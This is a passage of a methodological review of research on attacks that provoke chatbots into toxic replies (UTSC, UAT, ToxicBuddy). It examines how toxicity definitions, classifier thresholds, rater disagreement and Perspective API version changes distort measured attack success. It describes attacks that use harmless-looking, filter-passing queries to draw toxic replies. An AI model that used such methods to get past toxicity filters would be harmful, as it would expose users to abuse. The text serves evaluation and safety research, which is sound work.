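The attacker does not attach ToxicBuddy's queries to other inputs, so they are not universal triggers. But they are easier to share than UTSC messages because they don't depend on a conversation. Anyone can send the same list to a chatbot that the attacker has never contacted, and Si and colleagues tested the queries on three such chatbots.

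### Do toxic messages provoke more toxic replies?

The two studies' findings on what provokes a chatbot seem to conflict. Mehrabi and colleagues found that more toxic messages worked better. Perspective scores averaged 0.61, 0.39 and 0.10 for messages sent under UTSC-1, UTSC-2 and UTSC-3, and 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11 for the replies. They also credit UAT-LM's effectiveness partly to its triggers, which were more toxic than UAT's. ToxicBuddy, by contrast, works with messages that Perspective scores as non-toxic. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, people attacking chatbots by hand used both approaches, either using unsafe language themselves or asking probing questions.

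Much of the disagreement disappears once toxic and non-toxic queries have separate denominators. Si and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all query-reply pairs. Dividing by the number of toxic or non-toxic queries gives the chance that one query of each kind draws a toxic reply:

| Source of queries | Chatbot | Toxic query | Non-toxic query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | BlenderBot (small) | 11.3% | 7.3% |
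| 4chan posts | TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| ToxicBuddy | BlenderBot (small) | 13.7% | 2.8% |
| ToxicBuddy | TwitterBot | 38.1% | 25.4% |

Toxic queries draw toxic replies at a higher rate in every row, which agrees with Mehrabi and colleagues. Si and colleagues stress that non-toxic 4chan posts drew more of BlenderBot's toxic replies than toxic posts did (5.21% of all pairs against 3.17%). But about 72% of the posts were non-toxic, so there were far more of them to draw a toxic reply.

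The table also supports ToxicBuddy's main claim. On TwitterBot, its non-toxic queries drew toxic replies 25.4% of the time, compared with 15.3% for toxic 4chan posts. A harmless-looking query chosen because similar ones had worked can therefore draw toxic replies more often than an unselected toxic post. On BlenderBot, however, the generated queries did worse than ordinary non-toxic posts.

The three UTSC rules differ only in which candidate the attacker sends, so the comparison between them is fairly clean. But toxic candidates may also differ from mild ones in subject or in how directly they address the chatbot, so toxicity itself may not explain the difference in their results. UTSC-3 is also a weak test of harmless messages, because the attacker sends the mildest of ten candidates without evidence that it will provoke a toxic reply, whereas ToxicBuddy learns from messages that already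 did. The poor results of UTSC-3 show that mild messages are usually ineffective, but they are little evidence of how well the best mild messages an attacker could find would work.

ToxicBuddy has the opposite gap, because Si and colleagues never trained a version on *toxic* posts that had drawn toxic replies. Their results therefore don't show whether selecting for success would have helped toxic queries even more. Their cluster analysis does not settle this either. Across the 100 clusters of non-toxic posts that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot, the replies tended to be more toxic where the posts were less toxic. Si and colleagues took this as a sign that mild queries could provoke more toxic replies. However, the analysis included only posts that had already drawn a toxic reply, so it doesn't show how often mild posts do so.

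Si and colleagues compared the two attacks directly, but on terms that favour their own. They added UAT-LM triggers to the start of Reddit posts and got a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 2.00% on DialoGPT, against 8.27% for ToxicBuddy. On the medium BlenderBot the rates were 0% and 3.27%. This measure ignores every toxic reply to a toxic query, which puts UAT-LM at a disadvantage because its triggers tend to be toxic. They did not test UTSC-1, which has an average message score of 0.61 and would lose most of its successes under this measure. The comparison shows that ToxicBuddy is better at provoking chatbots with messages that pass a toxicity filter, as its designers intended, but it does not show that ToxicBuddy provokes more toxic replies overall.

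A third study, *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to separating toxicity from other causes. It first tested 38,472 human messages from the dataset of Xu and colleagues on the chatbots BlenderBot, DialoGPT and Plato2. More toxic messages generally drew more unsafe replies, but threats drew more unsafe replies than insults on all three chatbots, even though the insults scored as more toxic.

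Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to generate a message that might have led to a given reply. To make the messages milder, they lowered the probability of words that were likely under a second model trained on toxic messages. The average toxicity of the messages fell from 0.44 to 0.24, while the share of unsafe replies barely changed, from 63% to 62%. Perplexity rose from 26 to 38, so the milder messages were somewhat less fluent. The high success rates partly reflect the source material, which people had written to provoke chatbots, and a rule that counted a reply as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. Still, the result suggests that an attacker can remove much of the measurable toxicity from messages without making them much less likely to draw unsafe replies.

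A message can also get a low toxicity score because it was scored without its context. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) describes users who follow a toxic request with a prompt such as "Tell me more", which looks harmless alone but in the conversation asks for more toxic text. ToxicBuddy's single-message tests cannot capture such prompts. UTSC can generate them but would rarely select them under UTSC-1, where the attacker always sends the candidate with the highest toxicity score.

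## Defining what counts as a toxic reply

Many evaluators rely on their classifier's definition of a toxic reply, so readers need to look for that definition in the classifier developers' documents.

### What the developers set out to detect

Jigsaw's description of Perspective, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, calls a comment toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective for comment sections and forums, where other readers may leave. Perspective also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, sexually explicit text and identity attacks.

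According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten paid raters labelled each comment used to train Perspective, and a score of 0.6 corresponds to six raters in ten calling the comment toxic. On that reading, the score estimates the share of people who would find a text toxic, not how vicious the text is. The model has also changed. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a new multilingual model, so two studies that both report Perspective scores may have used different models.

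Toxic-bert has nearly the same definition. According to Hanu's *Detoxify*, the model was trained on Wikipedia comments with six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. Their instructions described a toxic comment in Perspective's terms, as one "somewhat likely" to make the reader leave. Hanu warns that the copies of the models on Hugging Face give different results from those in the Detoxify package, so evaluators need to record which copy produced a score.

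Xu and colleagues' safety classifier comes from ParlAI, Facebook's software for dialogue research, and its training data combine two definitions of toxicity. Part of the data is the same collection of Wikipedia comments, with every kind of toxicity merged into a single "unsafe" class. The rest includes messages that Dinan and colleagues paid workers to write, asking for ones that would not be "ok to send in a friendly conversation" with a new online acquaintance. They chose this wording so that the workers would apply their own sense of what is acceptable.

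Xu and colleagues later trained a version that judges a message together with the conversation before it. To collect its training data, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies and marked each one. They also estimated how much of the population would agree: almost nobody, less than 10%, less than half or more than half. A worker could therefore mark a reply as unsafe while believing that most people would find it acceptable. Three other annotators then checked the labels.

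Mehrabi and colleagues used these three classifiers to test whether their attack transfers, but the classifiers are more alike than their names suggest. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, note that Perspective too was trained partly on Wikipedia data. Success on all three is therefore only weak evidence that the attack would succeed under a different definition of toxicity.

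Guard models usually classify text against a list of hazards rather than a general idea of rudeness. *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models* (2023) lists hate, sexual content and harassment among the categories of OpenAI's Moderation API, and Meta's Llama Guard models also use hazard categories. Under such a list, a sexual message can count as a violation even if it is polite, and rudeness alone may not count.

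### Four definitions applied to four replies

These classifiers and the datasets behind them contain four different ideas of a toxic reply:

- **Incivility:** the reply is rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone away. Perspective and Toxic-bert use this definition for their main score.
- **Hatred of a group:** the reply attacks people for their race, religion, sexuality or a similar trait. Perspective and Toxic-bert score this separately, and some datasets label nothing else.
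- **Unsuitability in friendly conversation:** the reply is something one would not say to a new acquaintance, as in the data of Dinan and colleagues.
- **A listed hazard:** the reply falls into a category on a fixed list, as with guard models.

Datasets also differ in what they label. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares six collections of online conversations in which human annotators marked toxicity, abuse, hate speech, personal attacks or unsafe turns, depending on the collection.

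In the invented example below, a chatbot gives one mild reply to each of four triggers. The hazard list covers hate, harassment and sexual content. Trigger C appears twice because the meaning of its reply changes once the reader knows what came before it.

| Trigger | Reply | Incivility | Hatred of a group | Unsuitable in friendly conversation | Listed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Damn, that's a great idea!" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Unclear | Not toxic |
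| B | "They're lovely people, but our club isn't the place for them." (about a religious group) | Unclear | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| C, reply alone | "Yes." | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| C, with history | "Yes." (after "People of that religion shouldn't be allowed to vote, should they?") | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic |
| D | "You have the brains of a teapot." | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic | Unclear |

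If the evaluator reads the conversation history and counts only clear cases, triggers C and D succeed when toxicity is defined as incivility. B and C succeed when it is defined as hatred of a group or by the hazard list, and B, C and D all succeed under the friendly-conversation definition. Neither B nor D is stronger in general, because an attacker choosing between them would use D to provoke incivility and B to provoke hatred.

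Trigger A doesn't clearly succeed under any of the definitions, but an experiment might still count it as a success. Hanu warns that Toxic-bert is likely to flag a comment containing swear words whatever its tone, so an evaluator who relies on it could count a friendly remark as toxic. Perspective has had a similar problem with words for groups of people. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces this to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. A harmless reply that names a group could therefore raise the measured success rate of an attack like ToxicBuddy, whose queries often concern race and gender.

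Trigger B has the opposite problem, because a classifier that relies on rude words may miss politely worded hostility. When Dinan and colleagues asked workers simply to write offensive messages, 13% of a sample contained profanity. When the messages also had to get past a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, none contained profanity. Workers instead used more negation (23% of messages, up from 12%) and figurative language (19%, up from 11%).

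The word used in the question also affects what human raters look for. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a post is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". About 10% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned off-topic or unconstructive posts, while none of those asked about "hateful" did. Questionnaires that use different words may therefore measure different things, even if raters see the same replies.

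### Judging a reply without its history

In the success-rate formula given earlier, the classifier scores only the reply, so it gives "Yes." the same score whether the chatbot is agreeing that it likes tea or that a religious group should lose the right to vote.

If a classifier scores a reply without the messages before it, no threshold can separate endorsements of hateful statements from harmless answers with the same wording. Suppose a test contains 40 replies that consist only of "Yes.", 10 after a hateful statement and 30 after a harmless question. All 40 get the same score, so the evaluator either misses the 10 endorsements or has 30 false alarms, depending on the threshold. The same problem occurs with "I agree", "exactly" and many sarcastic answers.

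Some evidence suggests that people use context in this way when they attack. After three rounds of single messages, Dinan and colleagues asked workers to write offensive messages that continued a dialogue. Those messages averaged 37 characters, compared with 45 to 54 in the single-message rounds, and few contained profanity, so part of their meaning probably came from the dialogue. Classifiers that made good use of the dialogue also performed much better on these messages than those that ignored it.

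Context can also make a reply look less toxic. *"You" Is Not Toxic* draws on 9,903 replies from news comment sections. The original raters saw each reply alone and called 7.2% of them toxic. A different group later rated the same replies, this time also seeing the comment being answered, and called only 1.2% toxic. The change of raters may explain some of this sixfold difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

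The remaining toxic replies were more concentrated after toxic comments. A reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to any other comment by the original ratings, and 3.36 times as likely by the ratings made in context. In trigger attacks, the message before the reply is often hostile, so scoring the reply alone could miss replies that endorse it, while flagging blunt but innocent replies elsewhere.

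Mehrabi and colleagues' human raters, who saw the whole conversation, flagged about as many replies as Perspective did, but not necessarily the same ones. If Perspective missed ten replies that endorsed a toxic remark and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, its total would be the same as if it had made no errors.

A classifier can see the conversation history and still use it badly. *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, tends to mistake direct address for toxicity. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among the replies rated in context, toxicity as judged by human raters fell by 0.13 percentage points with each level deeper in a thread. By Haiku's labels it rose by 1.92 points per level, even though Haiku also saw the earlier comment. The bias did not appear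 in the chatbot dialogues that Xu and colleagues had collected, so it may not affect tests of trigger attacks, but an evaluator would have to check.

A simple check is to replace the chatbot's reply with a harmless one and score the conversation again. If the classifier still flags the conversation, the attacker's message is causing the flag.

### How far people disagree

Human judgement is the usual standard for a classifier, but people often disagree about mild replies. Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of the comments, but at least one rater saw some toxicity in 72% of these.

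All five raters gave the same rating to 15% of all comments. Nearly all of these were comments that nobody found toxic, since 28% of 53% is about 15%. When a comment was toxic, the five raters almost never all agreed on how toxic it was.

The raters agreed even less on why a comment was toxic. When all five considered a comment toxic to some degree, they chose the same categories, such as insult or threat, in only 0.4% of cases. The median kappa for categories was 0.10, and the best group of raters reached 0.57. The test was strict, because raters could choose several categories and had to match on the whole set. Still, the low agreement is a reason for caution in reporting how often a trigger produces hatred in particular, since that rate depends on the choice of category as well as on the overall judgement of toxicity.

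These figures overstate the disagreement about ordinary comments. Kumar and colleagues oversampled comments from the middle of Perspective's range, where a pilot study had found the most disagreement. Agreement in the pilot was 90% for comments scored below 0.1 and 65% for those between 0.5 and 0.6. However, the replies that narrowly count as successes or failures for a trigger also fall in this middle range.

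Part of the disagreement comes from who the raters are. With other traits held constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. They were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. For people who had witnessed toxic content aimed at others, the odds were 0.78 times as high as for those who had not. Gender made no significant difference.

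An odds ratio of 1.64 can change whether a majority of raters label a reply toxic. If 40% of other raters would call a reply toxic, the ratio implies that about 52% of LGBTQ+ raters would.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested this more directly by giving the same comments to three pools of raters in the United States: African American, LGBTQ, and neither. Many of the comments mentioned these groups. The pools differed significantly in how they rated comments about identity. To qualify, raters had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions as the researchers expected. This may have removed people with unusual standards, so unscreened pools might differ more.

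### What a majority label hides

Most datasets reduce several ratings to one label by majority vote, which makes a reply that two of five people find toxic look the same as one that nobody does. It also makes the labels of borderline replies unstable. Consider an invented reply that 40% of people would call toxic. If five raters are picked at random, the chance that at least three of them call it toxic is

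$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{5-k}\approx 0.32.$$

Two separate panels of five would label this reply differently about 43% of the time. If only 5% of people would call a reply toxic, a majority of the panel would label it toxic about 0.1% of the time, so panels would rarely disagree on clear cases.

Suppose that a trigger draws 100 replies, each of which 40% of people would call toxic. The success rate for these same replies depends on how the ratings are combined. If a majority of a five-person panel decides each label, the expected rate is 32%. If everybody voted, it would be 0%, because no reply would have a majority against it. Averaging the share of people who object gives 40%. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses labels that count a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters say so. Most of those comments have four raters, and with four raters the expected rate would be 52%,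 because a tie counts as toxic.

A similar effect appears in real data. *"You" Is Not Toxic* found that replies to toxic news comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when labels came from the majority of all available raters, but only 1.63 times as likely when they came from one randomly chosen rater per comment.

An evaluator can avoid much of this by reporting both the majority label for each reply and the share of raters who called it toxic. Individual ratings are sometimes public. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that Jigsaw had published them for Civil Comments, a large collection of news comments.

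### One definition or several

Without a single fixed definition of a toxic reply, success rates are not comparable across studies. If one study counts every rude reply and another counts only replies that express hatred of a group, the first will probably report a higher rate even when the attacks and chatbots are identical. A written definition also remains usable after the software that implements it is discontinued. Perspective, for example, will no longer be available after 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

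A clear definition also removes some disagreement that doesn't come from values. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) traces disagreement to four sources: differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear instructions and chance. Improving the instructions and supplying missing context can reduce part of it, but the paper argues that the rest reflects real differences of opinion, and that some comments may have no correct label. On this account, a fixed definition makes labels more consistent, but not correct for everybody.

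The case for several definitions starts from those differences. In *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media*, Sheth, Shalin and Kursuncu (2021) argue that nobody can judge toxicity from the words alone, because it depends on culture, the speakers' relationship and what they have said before. Teenage friends can insult each other without harm, whereas telling a teenager that she dresses like her grandmother can hurt her even though no word is offensive. Jigsaw also left room for local standards in *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, where moderators adapt their use of Perspective to their own communities' goals.

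Part of this argument is weaker for chatbots. An insult between friends can be harmless because both know it is a joke, but a chatbot in a first conversation with a stranger has no friendship to rely on. The audience and the conversation history still matter. A chatbot for adults who enjoy crude humour needs a different standard from one for schoolchildren, and no one can judge the reply "Yes." without the question it answers.

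It is also hard to decide which definitions to report. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that using one definition per demographic group captures only some of the disagreement. They adjusted the threshold at which Perspective flags a comment, first for each person and then for each group. Accuracy improved by 86% on average with personal thresholds but by only 22% with group thresholds, which suggests that people in the same group still disagree a great deal. An evaluator who reports many definitions can also emphasize the one that gives the most favorable result.

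The two positions are largely compatible, because the evaluator can score the same replies more than once. Naming one main definition before the test keeps the headline figure comparable and prevents the evaluator from picking a convenient definition afterwards. Scoring the stored replies again under other definitions then shows whether the ranking of the triggers depends on that choice. Classifiers make rescoring easy for incivility and listed hazards. Borderline replies, and short ones like "Yes.", need human raters who can see the conversation, with enough raters that one person's vote doesn't decide the label.

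## Setting the threshold

Mehrabi et al. and Si et al. both set the threshold at 0.5 on Perspective. A score of 0.5 means different things on different classifiers, and its meaning is disputed even on a single classifier, so the midpoint of the scale is not necessarily a neutral choice.

### What a score means

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that use or study Perspective. They argue that its score does not track agreement among raters, severity, or how common toxicity is. They reject one published interpretation, that a score of 0.6 means six raters in ten would call the comment toxic. According to the technical documentation they cite, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts, half of which were toxic.

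Toxic replies are usually much rarer than that. Suppose that a score $s$ were an exact probability on the balanced set, and that a share $\pi$ of a chatbot's replies is toxic. If the toxic and harmless replies otherwise resemble those in the balanced set, the probability that a reply with score $s$ is toxic becomes

$$P(\text{toxic}\mid s)=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

At $s=0.5$ this equals $\pi$, so the score adds no information beyond the overall rate. If 10% of the replies are toxic, a reply needs a score of 0.9 before it is as likely to be toxic as not. Real scores won't follow the formula exactly, but it shows why a score of 0.5 need not mean even odds.

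A Twitter bot called ParityBOT provides a rough check on high scores. *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021) describes how the bot watched messages to women running for office and posted a supportive tweet when Perspective's score for a message passed a threshold, which was 0.9 during New Zealand's 2020 election. Three reviewers later read 355 of the 4,575 flagged tweets and judged 52% of them toxic. If the score gave the share of people who object, that figure should have been above 90%. Part of the shortfall may come from the reviewers, who were told to call a tweet toxic only if they felt quite certain, and who agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.22 on the 55 tweets that all three read). Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with reading a score of 0.6 to mean that six in ten people would object.

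### Thresholds in use

People choose thresholds for different reasons. The two attack studies used them to count toxic replies. Si and colleagues took 0.5 from earlier work on chatbot safety, while Mehrabi and colleagues set 0.5 for Perspective and left their other two classifiers at the developers' defaults. *"You" Is Not Toxic* uses Detoxify as a stand-in for Perspective, with a threshold of 0.6 taken from an earlier study of online conversations. That study had applied 0.6 to Perspective itself, and the two classifiers' scores are not guaranteed to match.

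ParityBOT's designers chose their threshold largely to limit how often the bot posted. In Canada they raised it from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 to spare the bot's followers. In the United States they used 0.99, because there were far more tweets and Twitter restricted how often a bot could post. As a result, the bot flagged 2.3% of the tweets it read in New Zealand and 0.1% in the United States. Comer and colleagues acknowledge that such high thresholds may understate the abuse, and the two percentages don't show that American candidates received less of it.

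Two evaluators who choose the same numerical threshold for the same purpose may still be applying different standards. *"You" Is Not Toxic* compares classifiers on the same 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% of which human raters had called toxic. The table shows five of these classifiers. Its last two columns give the share of the human-labelled toxic comments that each classifier catches, first at its usual threshold and then at a threshold adjusted so that it flags 7.6% of all comments.

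| Classifier | Usual threshold | Comments flagged | Toxic comments caught, usual threshold | Toxic comments caught, adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| martin-ha DistilBERT | 0.5 | 5.2% | 49.8% | 62.7% |
| Dynabench hate speech | 0.5 | 6.6% | 16.0% | 18.2% |
| s-nlp RoBERTa | 0.5 | 8.3% | 76.2% | 73.1% |
| CardiffNLP offensive language | 0.5 | 15.5% | 77.4% | 56.1% |
| Detoxify | 0.6 | 3.8% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

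At a threshold of 0.5, one classifier flags three times as many comments as another. Their developers trained them on different data under different definitions, so there is no reason to expect their scales to match. Similarly, Mehrabi and colleagues found that Toxic-bert was the least sensitive of their three classifiers and the safety classifier the most. In their standard attack, they chose a message by averaging the three scores. Averaging treats the scales as interchangeable, and it gives the most influence to the classifier whose scores vary most across the candidate messages.

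### Choosing the message

In UTSC-2, the attacker sends the mildest candidate that reaches the threshold, so the threshold affects which message is sent as well as how many attacks count as successes. The five invented candidates from earlier have scores of 0.08, 0.31, 0.52, 0.67 and 0.88. At a threshold of 0.5, the attacker sends the message that scores 0.52, and at 0.6, the one that scores 0.67. At 0.9, no candidate qualifies, so the attacker sends the one with the highest score, 0.88.

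With these candidates, UTSC-2 selects the same message as UTSC-1 at any threshold above 0.67, and the same message as UTSC-3 at any threshold of 0.08 or less. A UTSC-2 result therefore applies to one threshold, and someone who repeats the experiment at 0.6 is testing a different attack.

Raising this threshold would probably make the attack more successful, since more toxic messages tended to draw more toxic replies. But raising the threshold for the reply lowers the measured success rate, so an evaluator who changes both thresholds at once can't tell how much each affected the result.

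### Counting the replies

The non-toxic-to-toxic rate has the same complication, because one threshold usually decides both whether the query is harmless and whether the reply is toxic. With query scores $q_i$ and reply scores $r_i$, the number of successes at threshold $\tau$ is

$$N(\tau)=\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\,q_i<\tau\le r_i\,\right].$$

A query-response pair counts only if the threshold lies between its two scores. Si and colleagues give twelve example pairs, with queries from 4chan and responses from the smallest BlenderBot. The table applies four thresholds to the pairs' Perspective scores.

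| Query score | Reply score | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.051 | 0.676 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 0.051 | 0.806 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.058 | 0.753 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.092 | 0.860 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.093 | 0.675 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 0.135 | 0.902 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 0.173 | 0.888 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.241 | 0.888 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.311 | 0.879 | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.353 | 0.888 | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
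| 0.463 | 0.826 | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| 0.491 | 0.861 | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| **Pairs counted** | | **8** | **12** | **10** | **1** |

At a threshold of 0.3, four of the queries count as toxic, so their pairs are excluded. At 0.5, all the pairs count because every query is rated harmless and every reply toxic. Above 0.5, fewer replies are rated toxic. The decline is slow at first, but the number of pairs that count then drops from seven at 0.85 to one at 0.9.

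In any dataset that contains such pairs, the number of successes will rise and then fall as the threshold increases, because no query is harmless at a threshold of zero and no reply is toxic above the highest reply score. The peak includes 0.5 because Si and colleagues chose these pairs to illustrate success at that threshold, so all twelve succeed there. A pair with a query score of 0.2 and a reply score of 0.4 would succeed at 0.3 but could not have been among the examples. The twelve pairs therefore show how the count responds to the threshold, but not how the measured rate for BlenderBot would change.

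The two thresholds can differ. The query threshold represents what a filter on the user's side would let through, and the reply threshold represents what the evaluator considers harmful. With the query threshold fixed at 0.5, the number of successes among the twelve pairs is 12, 12, 10 and 1 as the reply threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and the initial rise disappears.

### Curves, matched rates and calibration

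The easiest remedy is to report the success rate at every threshold. An evaluator who has stored the scores can draw this curve without running the chatbot again. If one attack's curve lies above another's at every threshold, the ranking doesn't depend on the threshold. If the curves cross, it does, and a success rate reported at a single threshold would hide this. For example, if out of 100 replies each, attack A draws 20 that score 0.6 and attack B draws 12 that score 0.9, with all other replies near zero, then A has the higher success rate at a threshold of 0.5, by 20% to 12%, but B has the higher rate at 0.7, by 12% to 0%.

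A curve doesn't give a single summary number, and the non-toxic-to-toxic rate needs a grid instead of a line if its two thresholds vary separately. For UTSC-2, each new selection threshold may also change the message, so the evaluator has to run new conversations. A curve also doesn't make two classifiers comparable, because a score of 0.7 on one doesn't mean the same thing as 0.7 on the other.

Matching the flag rates deals with that last problem. The evaluator picks a reference set, decides what share of it should count as toxic, and adjusts each classifier's threshold until it flags that share. *"You" Is Not Toxic* does this with the human rate of 7.6%. CardiffNLP's classifier catches more than twice as many toxic comments as Detoxify at their usual thresholds, but the two catch nearly the same share when their flag rates are equal. Most of CardiffNLP's apparent advantage therefore came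 from flagging more comments, including harmless ones.

However, two classifiers can flag the same share of comments and still flag different ones. Dynabench's model catches only 18.2% of the toxic comments after the flag rates are matched. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports kappas below 0.20 for most pairs of four classifiers used in safety benchmarks. Unequal flag rates can account for some disagreement of this kind. If one classifier flags 5.2% of texts and another 15.5%, their kappa can't exceed about 0.46, even if the second flags everything the first does. Matching the flag rates removes that limit.

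The reference set has to be separate from the attack's own replies. It could be the chatbot's replies to ordinary messages, for example. If an evaluator matched the classifiers on the attack's replies, each classifier would flag whatever share the evaluator had chosen, so the success rate would be fixed in advance. A threshold fitted to news comments may also be wrong for chatbots.

Calibration compares scores with human labels. The evaluator either finds the threshold that best matches those labels or works out what share of replies at each score people call toxic. Si and colleagues did a simpler human check, which supports using a threshold of 0.5 on their data but doesn't support any other threshold.

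Calibration can't fix a classifier that measures the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress, in which no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33 for political incivility. A calibration can also be right on average but wrong for a particular comparison. In simulated audits, *"You" Is Not Toxic* calibrated classifiers on random samples of human-labelled comments, then estimated, for example, how toxicity changes with depth in a thread. The 95% intervals contained the correct value in 21% of audits with 250 labels and in 5% with 8,000. More labels narrowed the intervals but didn't move them closer to the correct value, because the classifiers' errors depended on a comment's place in the conversation and a single calibration averaged over those differences.

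The same could happen if an evaluator calibrates once and then compares a gibberish trigger with a fluent message. It is safer to label a separate sample of replies for each pairing of attack and chatbot, but this is expensive. If the true success rate is 10%, a random sample of 250 labelled replies gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Testing four attacks on three chatbots at that precision would require 3,000 labelled replies, and several people would need to read each one for the labels to be stable.

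### A threshold belongs to one version of a model

All three remedies assume that the classifier stays the same, but Perspective changed. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to provoke toxic text. Its creators had scored it before September 2020. At the same threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676 when rescored in February 2023, a drop of 46% by these counts (the paper gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The texts were identical, so only the classifier can explain the difference.

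The drop in scores was uneven across models, so rankings changed too. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the existing outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank on that measure. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic.

Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Hartmann and colleagues report that users could not request a particular version and had no log of changes. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. This hardly mattered for the short replies of BlenderBot and DialoGPT, but a longer reply could turn abusive after that point and still get a low score.

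For attack studies, the worst mistake is to mix classifier versions. Pozzobon and colleagues found that researchers often kept the published prompt scores and scored only the new outputs, which made models look less toxic than consistent scoring would. Somebody repeating ToxicBuddy could make the same mistake by keeping the 2022 query scores and rescoring only the replies. If the newer version gives lower scores, fewer replies reach 0.5. Some queries would also no longer count as toxic, but the old scores still exclude them. Both effects lower the non-toxic-to-toxic rate, so the attack seems weaker even though only the measurement has changed.

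Jigsaw will keep Perspective running until 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access and larger quotas in February 2026, so only existing users can still score text with it. After the closure, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective part of either 2022 study. This applies to the attacks as well as the reported rates, because the standard UTSC attack uses Perspective to select messages and ToxicBuddy uses it to select training examples. The UTSC variant that selects messages with Toxic-bert alone remains repeatable because anyone can download that model.

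An evaluator can still score saved replies with another classifier, but the result is a new measurement, not a replication. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated texts with their scores and the date of scoring, and rescoring a control set whenever new results arrive to detect unannounced updates to the classifier. This advice also applies to other hosted classifiers. For example, Hartmann and colleagues note that the model behind the "latest" label in OpenAI's moderation service may change. They recommend open models with fixed versions instead.

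Hartmann and colleagues have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, with record identifiers in place of the texts. The archive can't score new chatbot replies, but an evaluator can retrieve the original texts, run a replacement classifier on them and find the threshold at which it flags the same share as Perspective did at 0.5. Using that threshold would make new results roughly comparable with earlier ones, but it would also keep Perspective's standard of how much to flag, whether or not people agree with it. Hartmann and colleagues would use the archive only for historical comparison and base new evaluations on human labels where possible.

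## Choosing the classifiers that select and score the attack

In both 2022 studies, the classifiers' results differed more for some attacks or chatbots than for others, so which attack or chatbot ranked first depended on the classifier used for scoring.

### One set of replies, several scorers

Mehrabi and colleagues scored the replies to each attack with Toxic-bert, Perspective and the safety classifier of Xu and colleagues. The most effective attacks by the Toxic-bert and Perspective scores were UAT-LM, which favours likely wording in its trigger search, and UTSC-1, which sends the most toxic of ten generated messages. UAT, whose triggers are gibberish, was the most effective by the safety classifier's scores.

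The safety classifier, the most sensitive of the three classifiers, may have flagged many mildly toxic replies to UAT that the other two let through. It may also have raised more false alarms on UAT, because gibberish can draw strange replies. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that judges sometimes count a nonsensical answer as a success when later attacks add gibberish to a request. Or the order may be due to chance, because each attack ran only once, on 100 conversations. To separate the first two explanations, people would have to label the UAT replies that only the safety classifier flagged. In the human ratings that Mehrabi and colleagues collected, all three attacks scored around 20%, which supports neither ranking.

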